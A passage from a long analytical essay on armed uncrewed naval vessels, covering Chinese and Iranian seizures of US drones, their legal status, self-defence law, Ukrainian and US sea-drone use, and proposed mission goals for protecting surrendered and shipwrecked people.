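That fourth boat might also ignore the merchant ship and attack the drone. The drone would have to either fire on people to save itself or let them sink or steal it, which would hurt nobody. Chinese and Iranian forces have seized or destroyed several American uncrewed craft since 2016. None of those craft was armed, so people on nearby ships and in Washington decided how to respond. An armed uncrewed vessel could respond before those people knew about the attack.

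### What China and Iran did

On 15 December 2016, the US Navy survey ship Bowditch was about to pick up two underwater gliders some 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a boat from a Chinese naval ship took one of them. Cronk (2016), in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, reports that the Americans demanded it back by radio, and that the Chinese ship sailed away, announcing that it was "returning to normal operations". The glider measured the water's salinity and temperature, and cost about $150,000.

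The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning a state's craft that no other state may seize. China's Defence Ministry replied that its sailors had found "unidentified equipment" and checked it in case it endangered shipping, Blanchard reported for Reuters. The ministry also demanded an end to American surveys near Chinese waters. China returned the glider about five days later, according to the international lawyers Schmitt and Goddard.

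On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a much larger craft, a US Navy surveillance drone, with a surface-to-air missile near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. Central Command Statement* (2019), from the command that runs American forces in the Middle East, called this an "unprovoked attack" in international airspace. *Letter dated 20 June 2019* (2019), from Iran's Mission to the United Nations, says instead that the drone had switched off its identification equipment and entered Iranian airspace despite repeated radio warnings, and that Iran shot it down in self-defence.

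After Iran shot down a US drone, President Trump prepared to strike three Iranian targets, then called off the attack. A general had estimated that the strikes could kill 150 people, which Trump considered "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). Truthout's *Iran Had the Legal Right to Shoot Down US Spy Drone* notes that Trump also told reporters it made "a big, big difference" that the shootdown had not threatened an American pilot.

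The next targets were Saildrone Explorers, small boats that carry cameras, radar and other sensors. Late on 29 August 2022, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard attached a line to one in the Persian Gulf and began towing it away. According to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022), the Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and about four hours later the Iranians let go of the drone and left. The Times of Israel's *US says Iran seized and then released American sea drone* (2022) quotes a US spokesman as saying the Navy had shown "every intention to take action if necessary". Israel Hayom's *US Navy says Iran seized, later let go of American sea drone* (2022) gives Iran's supposed reason, that the drone endangered international shipping.

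Two days later, the Iranian warship Jamaran lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers stayed nearby, each with a helicopter in the air, and their crews talked to the Iranian crew, which returned the drones after about 18 hours. NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) stresses that the drones were at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane and had operated in the area for more than 200 days without trouble.

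Both countries may have used safety as an excuse, but a fishing crew who found what looked like abandoned equipment might pick it up in good faith. Any armed drone would have difficulty telling such a crew from thieves, because in both cases its cameras would first show a boat coming alongside and somebody reaching out with a hook.

### Warship, vessel or weapon

The US Navy claimed immunity for the glider. It now goes further, claiming in its *Commander's Handbook* that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship because the captain and crew do not have to be aboard. Whether this is right depends on Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that sets most of the peacetime rules at sea. Under Article 29, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry marks that show its nationality, have a commissioned officer in command, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular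 armed forces discipline".

*From technology to law*, a legal analysis of sea drones, examines each of these conditions. A drone can count as a ship, belong to a navy and fly its flag. A remote operator can count as its commander, because no rule requires the two to be in the same place. But a drone with no human supervision has no commander, since software cannot hold an officer's commission. The analysis concludes that every uncrewed drone fails the last condition, which it reads as requiring a crew aboard. The definition grew out of the nineteenth-century ban on privateers, private ships licensed to raid enemy trade. A disciplined crew was one feature that distinguished a navy's ships from privateers.

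That history supports the American reading at least as well. Privateers were a problem because no navy controlled their crews, whereas a navy does control sailors who operate a vessel from shore. Article 29 does not contain the words "on board", so the need for a physical presence is an inference, though one many lawyers draw. In *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), Schmitt and Goddard thought it unlikely that uncrewed craft could be warships. In *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, the Chinese research group SCSPI treats the American position as the worst case of one country trying to write the law for everyone.

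Other practice is more cautious or unclear. Australia classes remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine calls its sea drones naval drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered any as ships. The *Newport Manual*, a 2025 guide to the law of naval warfare, accepts that a warship may be autonomous but treats the single-use explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine have been using in attacks as weapons.

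Greater autonomy makes a drone's legal status harder to settle. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, argue that the more a craft can do by itself, the more natural it is to think of it as a vessel in its own right. But autonomy also makes it harder to say that the craft has the commander and crew a warship needs. A drone that loses its radio link could therefore become more like a vessel but also less like a warship.

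A drone's legal label only partly determines whether force may be used to defend it. Immunity makes it unlawful to seize a state's vessel, but immunity alone does not entitle the vessel to kill anyone who tries. The United States can also treat an attack on a drone as a hostile act without calling the drone a warship. The handbook's definition of a hostile act covers attacks on US forces and on any property the government has designated, so an attack on a Saildrone could qualify either way. If a drone is only a weapon, it has no more right to defend itself than a torpedo has, although the navy that owns it may still be entitled to protect it.

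### Killing to protect property

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence only after an "armed attack", though the United States and many others hold that an imminent one is enough. The International Court of Justice has reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, but has accepted that mining a single warship might qualify. Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder on Aborted U.S. Strike and Cyber Operation Against Iran* argues that shooting down one drone, with no lives at risk, falls well below that level. The US government, however, holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

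Iran seems to have moved towards the same view. In an earlier case before the court, its lawyers accepted that many illegal uses of force are not armed attacks. In its 2019 letter, Iran nevertheless claimed self-defence against a drone that had damaged nothing. Just Security's *Iran's Shifting Views on Self-Defense and 'Intraterritorial' Force* (2019) points out that Iran did not need this argument, because states and scholars broadly agree that a country may shoot down an unarmed drone inside its borders, at least after a warning where one is feasible.

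Two governments that both hold the broad view could easily end up fighting. If an armed American USV strayed into Iranian waters with its cameras running, Iran could call the intrusion a use of force and fire on the boat, which could then fire back in self-defence. Each side would be following its own stated interpretation of the law, and the first person killed would be Iranian, because the American boat has no crew.

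A seizure is harder to classify than a missile strike, since neither China nor Iran fired a shot when they took the glider and the Saildrones. An essay published by SPIL Mumbai, a law students' society, argues that ramming a ship or turning a water cannon on it can justify armed self-defence if it causes significant property damage, even if nobody is hurt. Towing a vessel away leaves it intact. The owner has a strong complaint, but calling the seizure an armed attack would stretch the term considerably.

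Even after an armed attack, the response must be necessary and proportionate. According to Just Security's backgrounder, the legal test for self-defence is how much force the state needs to stop the attack and restore its security. The test does not set a number of deaths that the loss of a drone would justify. Trump instead compared 150 deaths with one drone, which is how most people would understand proportionality.

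This may allow killing to protect a machine in a few cases, but the force must also be necessary, which rules out most cases. When thieves take a drone, there is usually time to try something short of killing, because nobody aboard needs saving. The Navy had four hours in one Saildrone incident and 18 in the other, while an officer might have 13 seconds to judge an incoming missile. An armed USV could warn the boarders, speed away, lock its weapons, erase its data and call for help, and it should be able to do so without permission.

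Once an attack is over, shooting at the people responsible is retaliation, which is unlawful unless there is good reason to expect more attacks. People can take hours to decide whether a reply has become retaliation. An automatic counterattack has to get this right without human help, so the drone needs to check before every shot that the attack is still going on.

There are respectable arguments for letting the drone shoot anyway. An enemy that captures a USV may get its missiles and software. If everyone knows that uncrewed vessels never defend themselves, more people will try to seize them. Recovering a stolen drone can also put people in danger, as when the crew of a small American patrol ship had to confront the Revolutionary Guard over a Saildrone.

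The short record is reassuring, because the United States recovered the glider and all three Saildrones without firing. Those craft held no weapons and, according to the Navy, no secrets, so China and Iran lost little by returning them. A USV loaded with missiles would be more valuable to its captors, and they might keep it. That is a good reason for a commander to consider force, but a much weaker reason to let the drone decide, since towing it home would take hours and give the commander time to make the decision.

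According to Just Security's backgrounder, Iran's destruction of the drone was enough to begin an international armed conflict, even though neither government behaved as though a war had started. In such a conflict, Iranian warships would be lawful targets, so the loss of one drone could change what every other drone in the region was allowed to attack. A drone should not be left to determine automatically that a conflict has begun because it is sinking or because a nearby drone has stopped communicating.

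### Ukraine's sea drones and who aims them

Ukraine is at war, so it does not need to invoke self-defence to use its armed sea drones. Its record therefore cannot show when an uncrewed vessel may kill to protect itself in peacetime, but it is evidence of how firing tasks are divided between people and machines.

Ukraine's naval drones began as boats full of explosives, steered into ships and bridges. In 2024 they reportedly sank three Russian naval vessels, the Ivanovets, the Tsezar Kunikov and the Sergey Kotov. Russia used aircraft to hunt them, and Ukraine responded by fitting some with missiles designed for fighter jets. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM* that Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced on 31 December 2024 that a Magura V5 had shot down a Mi-8 helicopter over the Black Sea and damaged another.

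The agency's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, then described how drone boats shot down fighter jets for the first time, on 2 May 2025. Two of the three Magura-7 boats involved fired American-designed AIM-9 missiles, destroying two Su-30s. A civilian ship rescued the first crew, and early reports indicated that the second died. These details come from The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025). Earlier Ukrainian and Russian accounts mentioned only one jet and a different missile, and Budanov said there was no video of the second shot.

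Most of the evidence suggests that people, rather than software, chose those aircraft. Ukraine's video appears to show the helicopter in the boat's cross-hairs, as an operator would see it. The AIM-9 homes on heat, but its seeker has a narrow view, so somebody or something has to point the boat at the aircraft before launch. After that, the missile follows its target without help. Budanov's account describes the weapons and results but not how the crews approved each shot.

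In October 2025, Ukraine's security service showed journalists an upgraded Sea Baby with a range of 1,500 kilometres. One version carries a rocket launcher and another a machine gun. The Kyiv Independent's *SBU reveals next-gen Sea Baby naval drones* reports that the gun has an automatic aiming system. Blackburn (2025), in *Ukraine unveils upgraded 'Sea Baby' drone it says can strike anywhere*, adds that the boats use artificial intelligence to help tell friend from foe, and that a crew operates them from a van.

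Software may keep the gun on a target and suggest whether it is friend or foe, and a person can still decide whether to fire. How much control that gives the person depends on what they can see. If the screen shows a small grey shape and the word "foe", the crew may be doing little more than agreeing with the software, much as the crew of USS Gettysburg trusted an identification system that had failed. The security service has not disclosed how often the software is wrong, or whether the gun can fire without a command.

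The Sea Baby also has several self-destruct systems to prevent capture. If nobody is aboard, a navy could use them to protect its secrets without attacking anyone, but setting off a large explosion with boarders on the boat is a lethal attack. In peacetime, a charge that destroyed only the computers, or a valve that slowly flooded the hull, would protect most of the same secrets and give people time to get off.

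Some of Ukraine's newest uses involve no such risk. In April 2026, the maker of the Sting, a small interceptor drone, announced that one launched from a sea drone had shot down a Shahed, an uncrewed attack aircraft. Although the target was uncrewed, a human operator piloted the interceptor, according to Janes.

### American vessels in the conflict with Iran

The United States first used sea drones in combat on 12 July 2026. Three Corsairs hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). The Corsair is a 24-foot boat that can carry about 1,000 pounds for 1,000 nautical miles. These three were used as floating bombs on one-way missions. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026), the official video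 shows one heading for a pier where a gantry seemed to be holding a miniature submarine, but ends before the damage is visible.

According to a CENTCOM release (2026), that day's strikes were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack shipping. The release does not mention whether an operator steered the Corsairs to the end or could have called them back. Because a pier does not move, people could have chosen the target before launch and given the boats its position, so the strike is poor evidence that a Corsair can pick out a target by itself.

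A month earlier, another Corsair had rescued two American helicopter crew from the Gulf of Oman (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Under the *Newport Manual*'s approach, the boats used as bombs were probably weapons, while the rescue boat was more plausibly a vessel. Both jobs used the same model of boat with different cargo, so an Iranian sailor who saw a Corsair approaching could not know whether it was a bomb or a rescue boat, and would have good reason to shoot at either.

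On 14 October 2026, the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt was the first to deploy with a large uncrewed surface vessel, and asked the audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Citing an unnamed source, the Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identifies the vessel as the Seahawk, which is 42 metres long and can operate for months. The group was on its way to the Middle East.

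Cao's remark suggests an armed ship but does not establish that the Seahawk is armed. It had no weapons when the builder delivered it in 2021, and its main jobs were surveillance and tracking submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that the Navy had not disclosed the vessel's name or what it carries. Cao may have been describing what the Navy wants such ships to become.

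### Six boats and an approaching vessel

The clearest public example of autonomous defence comes from a company, HavocAI, and involves no reported weapons. During demonstrations in the Pacific in 2026, six of its Rampages, 14-foot electric boats with a radar and cameras, escorted a US Army supply ship. *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises* (Burgess, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Paul Lwin, as saying that when another vessel approached, the boats determined how to protect the ship "with no humans in the loop".

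Lwin also showed a video of a similar, earlier demonstration. In it, the nearest boat leaves the formation to meet an approaching vessel. The vessel turns away and the other boats close up again, but the nearest boat pursues the vessel as a "kamikaze" boat.

Chasing an enemy that has turned away can be lawful in war, but in peacetime the authority to use force usually ends at that point. Moving between an unknown vessel and a crewed ship, as the small boat does in the first half of the manoeuvre, is a sensible job for an autonomous craft. The pursuit that follows is an attack and needs a separate decision. The video may have been meant only to show what the boat can do, and HavocAI has not disclosed whether a person ordered the pursuit.

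"No humans in the loop" describes how the boats moved, and it would be a mistake to assume that it also describes how they would fire. For each of these craft, the public record is thinnest on the question of who approves a shot:

| Craft | Weapons | What the machine does | Who approves a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magura, against aircraft | Heat-seeking missiles | The missile homes on its target after launch | Probably a remote crew; the procedure is undisclosed |
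| Sea Baby | Machine gun or rockets | Aims the gun and helps to identify targets | A remote crew operates the boat; its rules for firing are undisclosed |
| Corsair, at Bandar Abbas | An explosive charge | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Seahawk, with the Roosevelt | None in 2021; now undisclosed | Navigates without a crew | Undisclosed |
| Rampage, in exercises | None reported | Detects a vessel and moves to meet it | Undisclosed |

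Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew that a gun always waited for a radio message would jam the radio. But a navy could disclose whether a person must approve each lethal shot and still keep its frequencies and response times secret. Fishermen and merchant crews who share the water with these boats have a fair claim to know that much.

### "Except in immediate self-defence"

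Gary Roughead, who led the US Navy from 2007 to 2011, said in October 2026 that humans should decide when to fire, except in immediate self-defence. Few officers would object to that exception on a crewed ship with a missile seconds away, but it is unclear who counts as the "self" on a vessel with no crew.

If the word includes the drone, the exception lets it kill without human approval even when nobody on its own side is in danger, whereas if the word means only people, a drone sailing alone needs approval every time. American policy is closer to the first reading, since Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review some weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. Arkin and colleagues, however, would never let a robot's survival excuse a civilian death.

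The word "immediate" is also a problem, because if there is no time to ask a human, the drone's software has to decide whether an attack has begun. That decision is a finding of hostile act or hostile intent, the judgement that the crew of USS Vincennes got wrong. The exception, though it sounds narrow, therefore leaves the software to make a decision that the rest of the rule reserves for people.

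Sparrow and Lucas discuss narrowing it by letting autonomous vessels attack only targets that are themselves firing. They were addressing a different problem, how to tell enemy warships from neutral ones, and they warn that the limit would make the vessels much less useful for attacking or for closing off an area. A vessel armed only to protect itself loses far less usefulness. Under this rule, a drone would not have fired on the Chinese boat that took the glider or on the Iranians who took the Saildrones.

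Gunfire is still an imperfect test of an attack. A coastguard may fire a warning shot, and a drone that detected only the shot might respond with lethal fire. The drone would have to establish that the rounds were aimed at it or at somebody it was protecting. With no crew aboard, it could wait for a second burst or a hit, which a captain with a crew to protect might reasonably refuse to do.

It also matters who is on the receiving end. Shooting down a missile kills nobody, as long as it really is a missile, so the drone can defend itself automatically even if all it saves is its own hull. Firing on a boat usually kills someone. Here is how an automatic shot would look in several cases, some of them real and some invented:

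| Case | Who is in danger if the drone waits | Time to decide | Case for an automatic shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailors tow away a Saildrone | Nobody | Hours | None |
| A missile approaches a drone sailing alone | Nobody | Seconds | Good, if airliners and friendly jets are safe from it |
| A missile approaches an aircraft carrier beside the drone | Thousands of sailors | Seconds | Very strong |
| Men in a skiff shoot at a drone sailing alone | Nobody | A minute or more | Weak |
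| Men in a skiff shoot at an escort on their way to a crewed ship | The ship's crew | A minute or more | Depends on whether the ship can be reached or can defend itself |

The last case is the hardest. An attack on an escort may be the start of an attack on the ship behind it, and a commander could fairly call the escort's reply the defence of others. But an uncrewed escort is useful largely because a navy can accept losing it. The escort can block the skiff, draw fire and take the damage, which gives the people on the ship more time to decide. If it opens fire to save itself, it gives up that advantage.

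Autonomous weapons can also disrupt merchant shipping. Sparrow and Lucas worry that crews will avoid waters where these weapons operate, even if the real risk is tiny. They compare the weapons with drifting mines, which the law requires to disarm themselves within an hour. A drone that fires on any boat that comes too close is somewhat like a mine. Its owner would at least have to publish a safe distance, though a fishing boat with a broken engine might still drift inside it.

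The safest reading of Roughead's exception is that an uncrewed vessel may automatically stop missiles and other uncrewed weapons, but needs a person's approval before it fires on a crewed boat merely to protect itself. That approval could be given in advance for boats that an officer has identified, and would expire at a set time. Without approval, the vessel could still flee, block, warn and lock its weapons. A navy that followed this rule would sometimes lose an expensive vessel to a few men with rifles, and its admirals would have to explain the loss to the politicians who had paid for an armed vessel.

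## People in the water after an attack

If a drone fires on men with rifles, some of them may drop their weapons or end up in the sea. The drone then has to stop shooting at those men, whatever they did a minute earlier, and somebody has to help them.

### Surrender and shipwreck

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This can include people who have surrendered or are wounded, sick or shipwrecked.

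*Rule of surrender in international humanitarian law* proposes asking whether a person has done something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight, whether the other side could reasonably notice it, and whether the person has submitted unconditionally to their captor. Case Matrix Network's list of evidence for war-crimes cases includes signs of surrender at sea such as ceasing fire, lowering the flag, boarding lifeboats, and stopping the ship and switching on its lights. Most of these suit a warship. A pirate skiff probably has no flag to lower, so the clearest signs its crew can give may be raising their hands or throwing their rifles overboard.

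The second question is awkward for drones because, if the answer depended only on what the drone's cameras could make out, a navy with worse cameras would have to accept fewer surrenders. It would be fairer to ask what a careful navy would have equipped the drone to notice.

Shipwrecked people do not have to signal anything to be protected. *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (Demeyere, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2016) describes a shipwrecked person as someone whom hostilities have left in peril at sea and in need of rescue, and who commits no hostile act. *From Denial to Defiance* (2025) explains that Article 12 of that convention protects such people "in all circumstances", regardless of their earlier conduct. The convention usually does not cover pirates, because there is no war, but they have much the same protection, since the authority to use force against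 them ends when they stop being a threat.

### All possible measures

*Article 18* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1949) also requires each side to promptly take "all possible measures" after an engagement to find and pick up survivors and to look for the dead.

The words "after each engagement" mean that a ship need not stop for survivors while other enemies are still shooting at it, but the ban on attacking survivors applies even then.

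What is "possible" depends on the circumstances. A ship that fired from far away may be unable to collect anyone, but Demeyere and colleagues write that it must still consider what it can do, such as telling enemy ships, neutral ships or relief organisations the position of the vessel it hit. They add that satellites and unmanned aircraft can help count and locate survivors. A navy whose drone filmed the sinking would therefore find it hard to argue that it could do nothing.

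### Ships that cannot rescue anyone

Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, point out a gap in this rule. If the only vessel near the survivors is a drone that cannot help them, the duty to take "all possible measures" may require nothing. A navy could escape the duty by buying such drones. They argue that designers should give uncrewed vessels above a certain size some ability to help, and that this needs to start with the first few designs.

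Their first argument for rescue is self-interest. Anyone at sea may need rescue one day, while most ships will seldom have to provide it, so all sailors gain from the expectation that ships will help. Rescue also spares families from never learning what happened, gives people in the water some hope, and recognises that an enemy who can no longer fight is just another person in need. Engineers ashore have less reason than sailors to care about rescue, because they are unlikely to need it themselves.

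One objection is that torpedoes, mines and cruise missiles have never been able to rescue anybody. Sparrow and colleagues reply that an armed USV is still there after it attacks, unlike a torpedo, which destroys itself when it hits. Until recently, only a craft with a human commander aboard could carry out a rescue, so nobody had reason to ask whether a weapon should.

Submarines and aircraft are a harder case, because navies have long expected them to do less for survivors. A submarine has to stay hidden to survive and has little spare room, and a strike aircraft has nowhere to put a survivor. In 1942 Allied forces attacked a German submarine that was helping survivors of the liner Laconia, and Admiral Karl Dönitz then ordered his submarines to stop rescuing people. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Dönitz of war crimes but did not base his sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare.

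These excuses cover only part of what a drone could do. A surface drone that has just fired its gun is no longer hidden, and it has no crew to endanger. An aircraft's crew can still tell nearby ships where the survivors are, and Sparrow and colleagues think they are morally obliged to. Even an uncrewed submarine might release a float without surfacing.

They describe three levels of help:

| What the drone does | Which drones | Main difficulty |
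|---|---|---|
| Reports where the survivors are | All, including aircraft | Useless if nobody can reach them |
| Releases life rafts and other survival equipment | Surface vessels and submarines | Takes up space, and someone still has to collect the survivors |
| Takes people aboard | Very large vessels | Survivors may need medical care, or may try to seize the vessel |

In 2017 they suspected that the last option was beyond the technology of the time. A 24-foot drone boat did it in June 2026, after a US Army Apache helicopter came down off Oman. The boat, a Corsair from Task Force 59, the Fifth Fleet's drone unit, reached the scene about two hours later, according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026). It carried the two aviators to another spot on the water, where a crewed helicopter picked them up, Townhall reports. The Maritime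 Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots Who Were Shot Down* calls this the first known rescue at sea by an unmanned vessel.

This is strong evidence that a small uncrewed boat can carry survivors, but weaker evidence that it can rescue an enemy, because the two aviators welcomed the boat and had no reason to sabotage it. Even so, the rescue makes it difficult for a navy to claim that a vessel of that size can do nothing for survivors.

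### The strike of 2 September 2025

A US attack in the Caribbean, in which people made the decisions, tested the rule. The military struck a boat that it suspected of smuggling drugs, killing nine of the 11 people aboard. It then struck again and killed the other two, who were clinging to the wreckage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026).

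In TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed*, two people familiar with a classified video describe two shirtless men with no weapons or communications equipment, who tried for about an hour to turn the hull upright and failed. The Intercept (2025) reports about 45 minutes between the strikes. Turse's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second strike after seeking advice from the command's top lawyer. The Pentagon knew there were survivors, according to AP sources in Castanet's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike*.

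The government's defence starts from President Trump's position that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The White House said the second strike was lawful and was carried out "in self-defense" to make sure the boat was destroyed. Bradley judged that cocaine was keeping the wreck afloat and that somebody might recover it. A source told ABC News (2025) that the men had climbed back onto the boat, were salvaging drugs and might have been in contact with other boats, so the military considered them "still in the fight". According to PBS, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he saw no survivors through the smoke but called Bradley's decision correct.

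Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* argues that there is no armed conflict with traffickers, and that even if there were, the men were protected because they were shipwrecked. The Pentagon's own Law of War Manual describes attacks on shipwrecked people as "clearly illegal". DW reports that the Republican congressman Don Bacon said the men had posed no imminent threat.

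The critics have a much stronger case on the reported facts. Shipwrecked people lose their protection if they start fighting again, but trying to right a hull is what anyone would do to avoid drowning, and saving cargo is not an attack. If the wreck was the real target, the military had most of an hour to arrange for someone to take the men off it. If officers thought the men had failed to surrender properly, as Turse's title suggests, they applied the wrong test, because shipwrecked people do not have to surrender to be protected.

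The admiral had time, video and a lawyer, so requiring human approval, as in the pirate mission, would not have prevented this shot. An order that protects people in the water therefore needs a separate ban on firing at them that an ordinary approval to attack does not lift.

The campaign has continued and had killed at least 243 people by November 2026, according to an article of impeachment against Hegseth described in Truthout's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike, Alleged Subsequent Torture*. After a strike on 16 June 2026 left two survivors, the military notified the Coast Guard, which suspended its search a day later without finding anyone. Reporting survivors' position takes less effort than any other kind of help, and it may not be enough to save them in the open ocean.

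### Seven missing goals

After an attack in the pirate mission, the drone checks only whether the pirates are retreating or still attacking. Men in a boat with a wrecked engine may be doing neither, in which case the drone keeps its distance and looks for new orders. If the warship replies, "Help the survivors," the drone might respond with a warning shot, as it might to an order to cease fire. The file gives the same instruction for a warning shot as for an attack.

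A comment in Brutzman's file lists "possibly merchant ship life raft(s)" among the contacts to photograph. Somebody therefore considered that the merchant crew might abandon ship, but no goal deals with a raft.

These goals would fill the gap. Goal 39 is the check for a current approval proposed earlier for the same mission.

| Goal | After success | After failure | After exception |
|---|---|---|---|
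| 38. Before an attack: has anyone surrendered, lost the use of their boat or gone into the water? | 45 | 35.2 | 35.3 |
| 44. After an attack: the same question | 45 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 45. Bar all fire at these people and their boat | 46 | 47 | 47 |
| 46. Is another boat still attacking? | 39 | 47 | 47 |
| 47. Report the survivors' position and number | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 48. Release a raft and a beacon | 49 | 49 | 49 |
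| 49. Have rescuers taken over? | 14 | 45 | 99 |

In AVCL, the most important one would begin like this:

```xml
<Goal id="PSMD45.0" title="Bar all fire at these people and their boat"
      nextOnSuccess="PSMD46.0" nextOnFailure="PSMD47.0"
      nextOnException="PSMD47.0"/>
```

Two existing goals have to change. If the pirates have not retreated at goal 35.1, the drone should go to goal 38 before it checks whether they are attacking. All three outcomes of the attack (goal 41) should lead to goal 44. The attack also needs a constraint that stops it as soon as someone surrenders, because a check after the shooting would come too late. A breach of this constraint would count as an exception, which currently sends the drone home and leaves everyone in the water.

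Goal 46 follows Article 18 by letting the drone deal with a second boat before it starts a rescue. The drone can reach goal 46 only by succeeding at goal 45, which bars fire at the survivors. If it fails at goal 45, it must go back to tracking and get a new approval before it can attack anyone else. Deleting the success arrow from goal 45 confirms this. That caution would endanger the merchant crew if a second boat was attacking them.

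The drone reaches these goals only after a human has approved its classifications, but merchant sailors may jump overboard well before that. It would be safer to give the tracking phase its own copies of goals 47 to 49, with no path from them to a weapon, than to add an arrow from tracking to goal 45. That arrow would open a route through goal 46 to the attack, bypassing the human checkpoint at goal 32.3.

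If the drone cannot determine whether anyone has surrendered, it goes back to watching and reporting, a cycle that can take 200 minutes in the present file. People in cold water may not live that long, so the drone should check again within a minute or two.

The file describes its vehicle as a UAV, with a comment that a USV is also possible. A UAV could report the positions of people in the water and perhaps drop a small raft, but a navy would also have to send a boat to recover them.

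### What the sensors have to establish

Each new question depends on facts that a drone may get wrong:

| Fact | Useful evidence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has surrendered | Raised hands, a white cloth, weapons thrown overboard | Missing the gesture in spray or darkness |
| A boat is disabled | No movement under its own power, flooding, fire | Treating a boat that has stopped to aim as a wreck |
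| People are in the water | Heat, heads, life jackets, a raft | Losing a swimmer among the waves |
| Another boat is attacking | Gunfire aimed at the merchant ship | Mistaking a flare for a shot |
| Rescuers have taken over | A message from a known ship, people seen going aboard | Leaving when a ship arrives but before it has collected everyone |

Sparrow and colleagues call finding individual people in the water a "formidable challenge" but think that a sophisticated drone nearby could detect rafts, or life jackets that give off light or signals. Pirates seldom have either, so a drone that has just sunk a skiff can search more effectively if it has recorded how many people were aboard. If its photographs showed five men and it now detects only three, it should keep looking for the other two and include them in its report.

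A false surrender is harder to handle. Men who raise their hands and then fire at the merchant crew lose their protection, but a drone that could lift the ban on firing at people in the water by itself might do so because a survivor reached for a floating oar. Only a person should be able to lift the ban, after seeing current pictures of the people concerned. If the link is down, the drone could move between the shooters and the merchant ship to block the gunfire.
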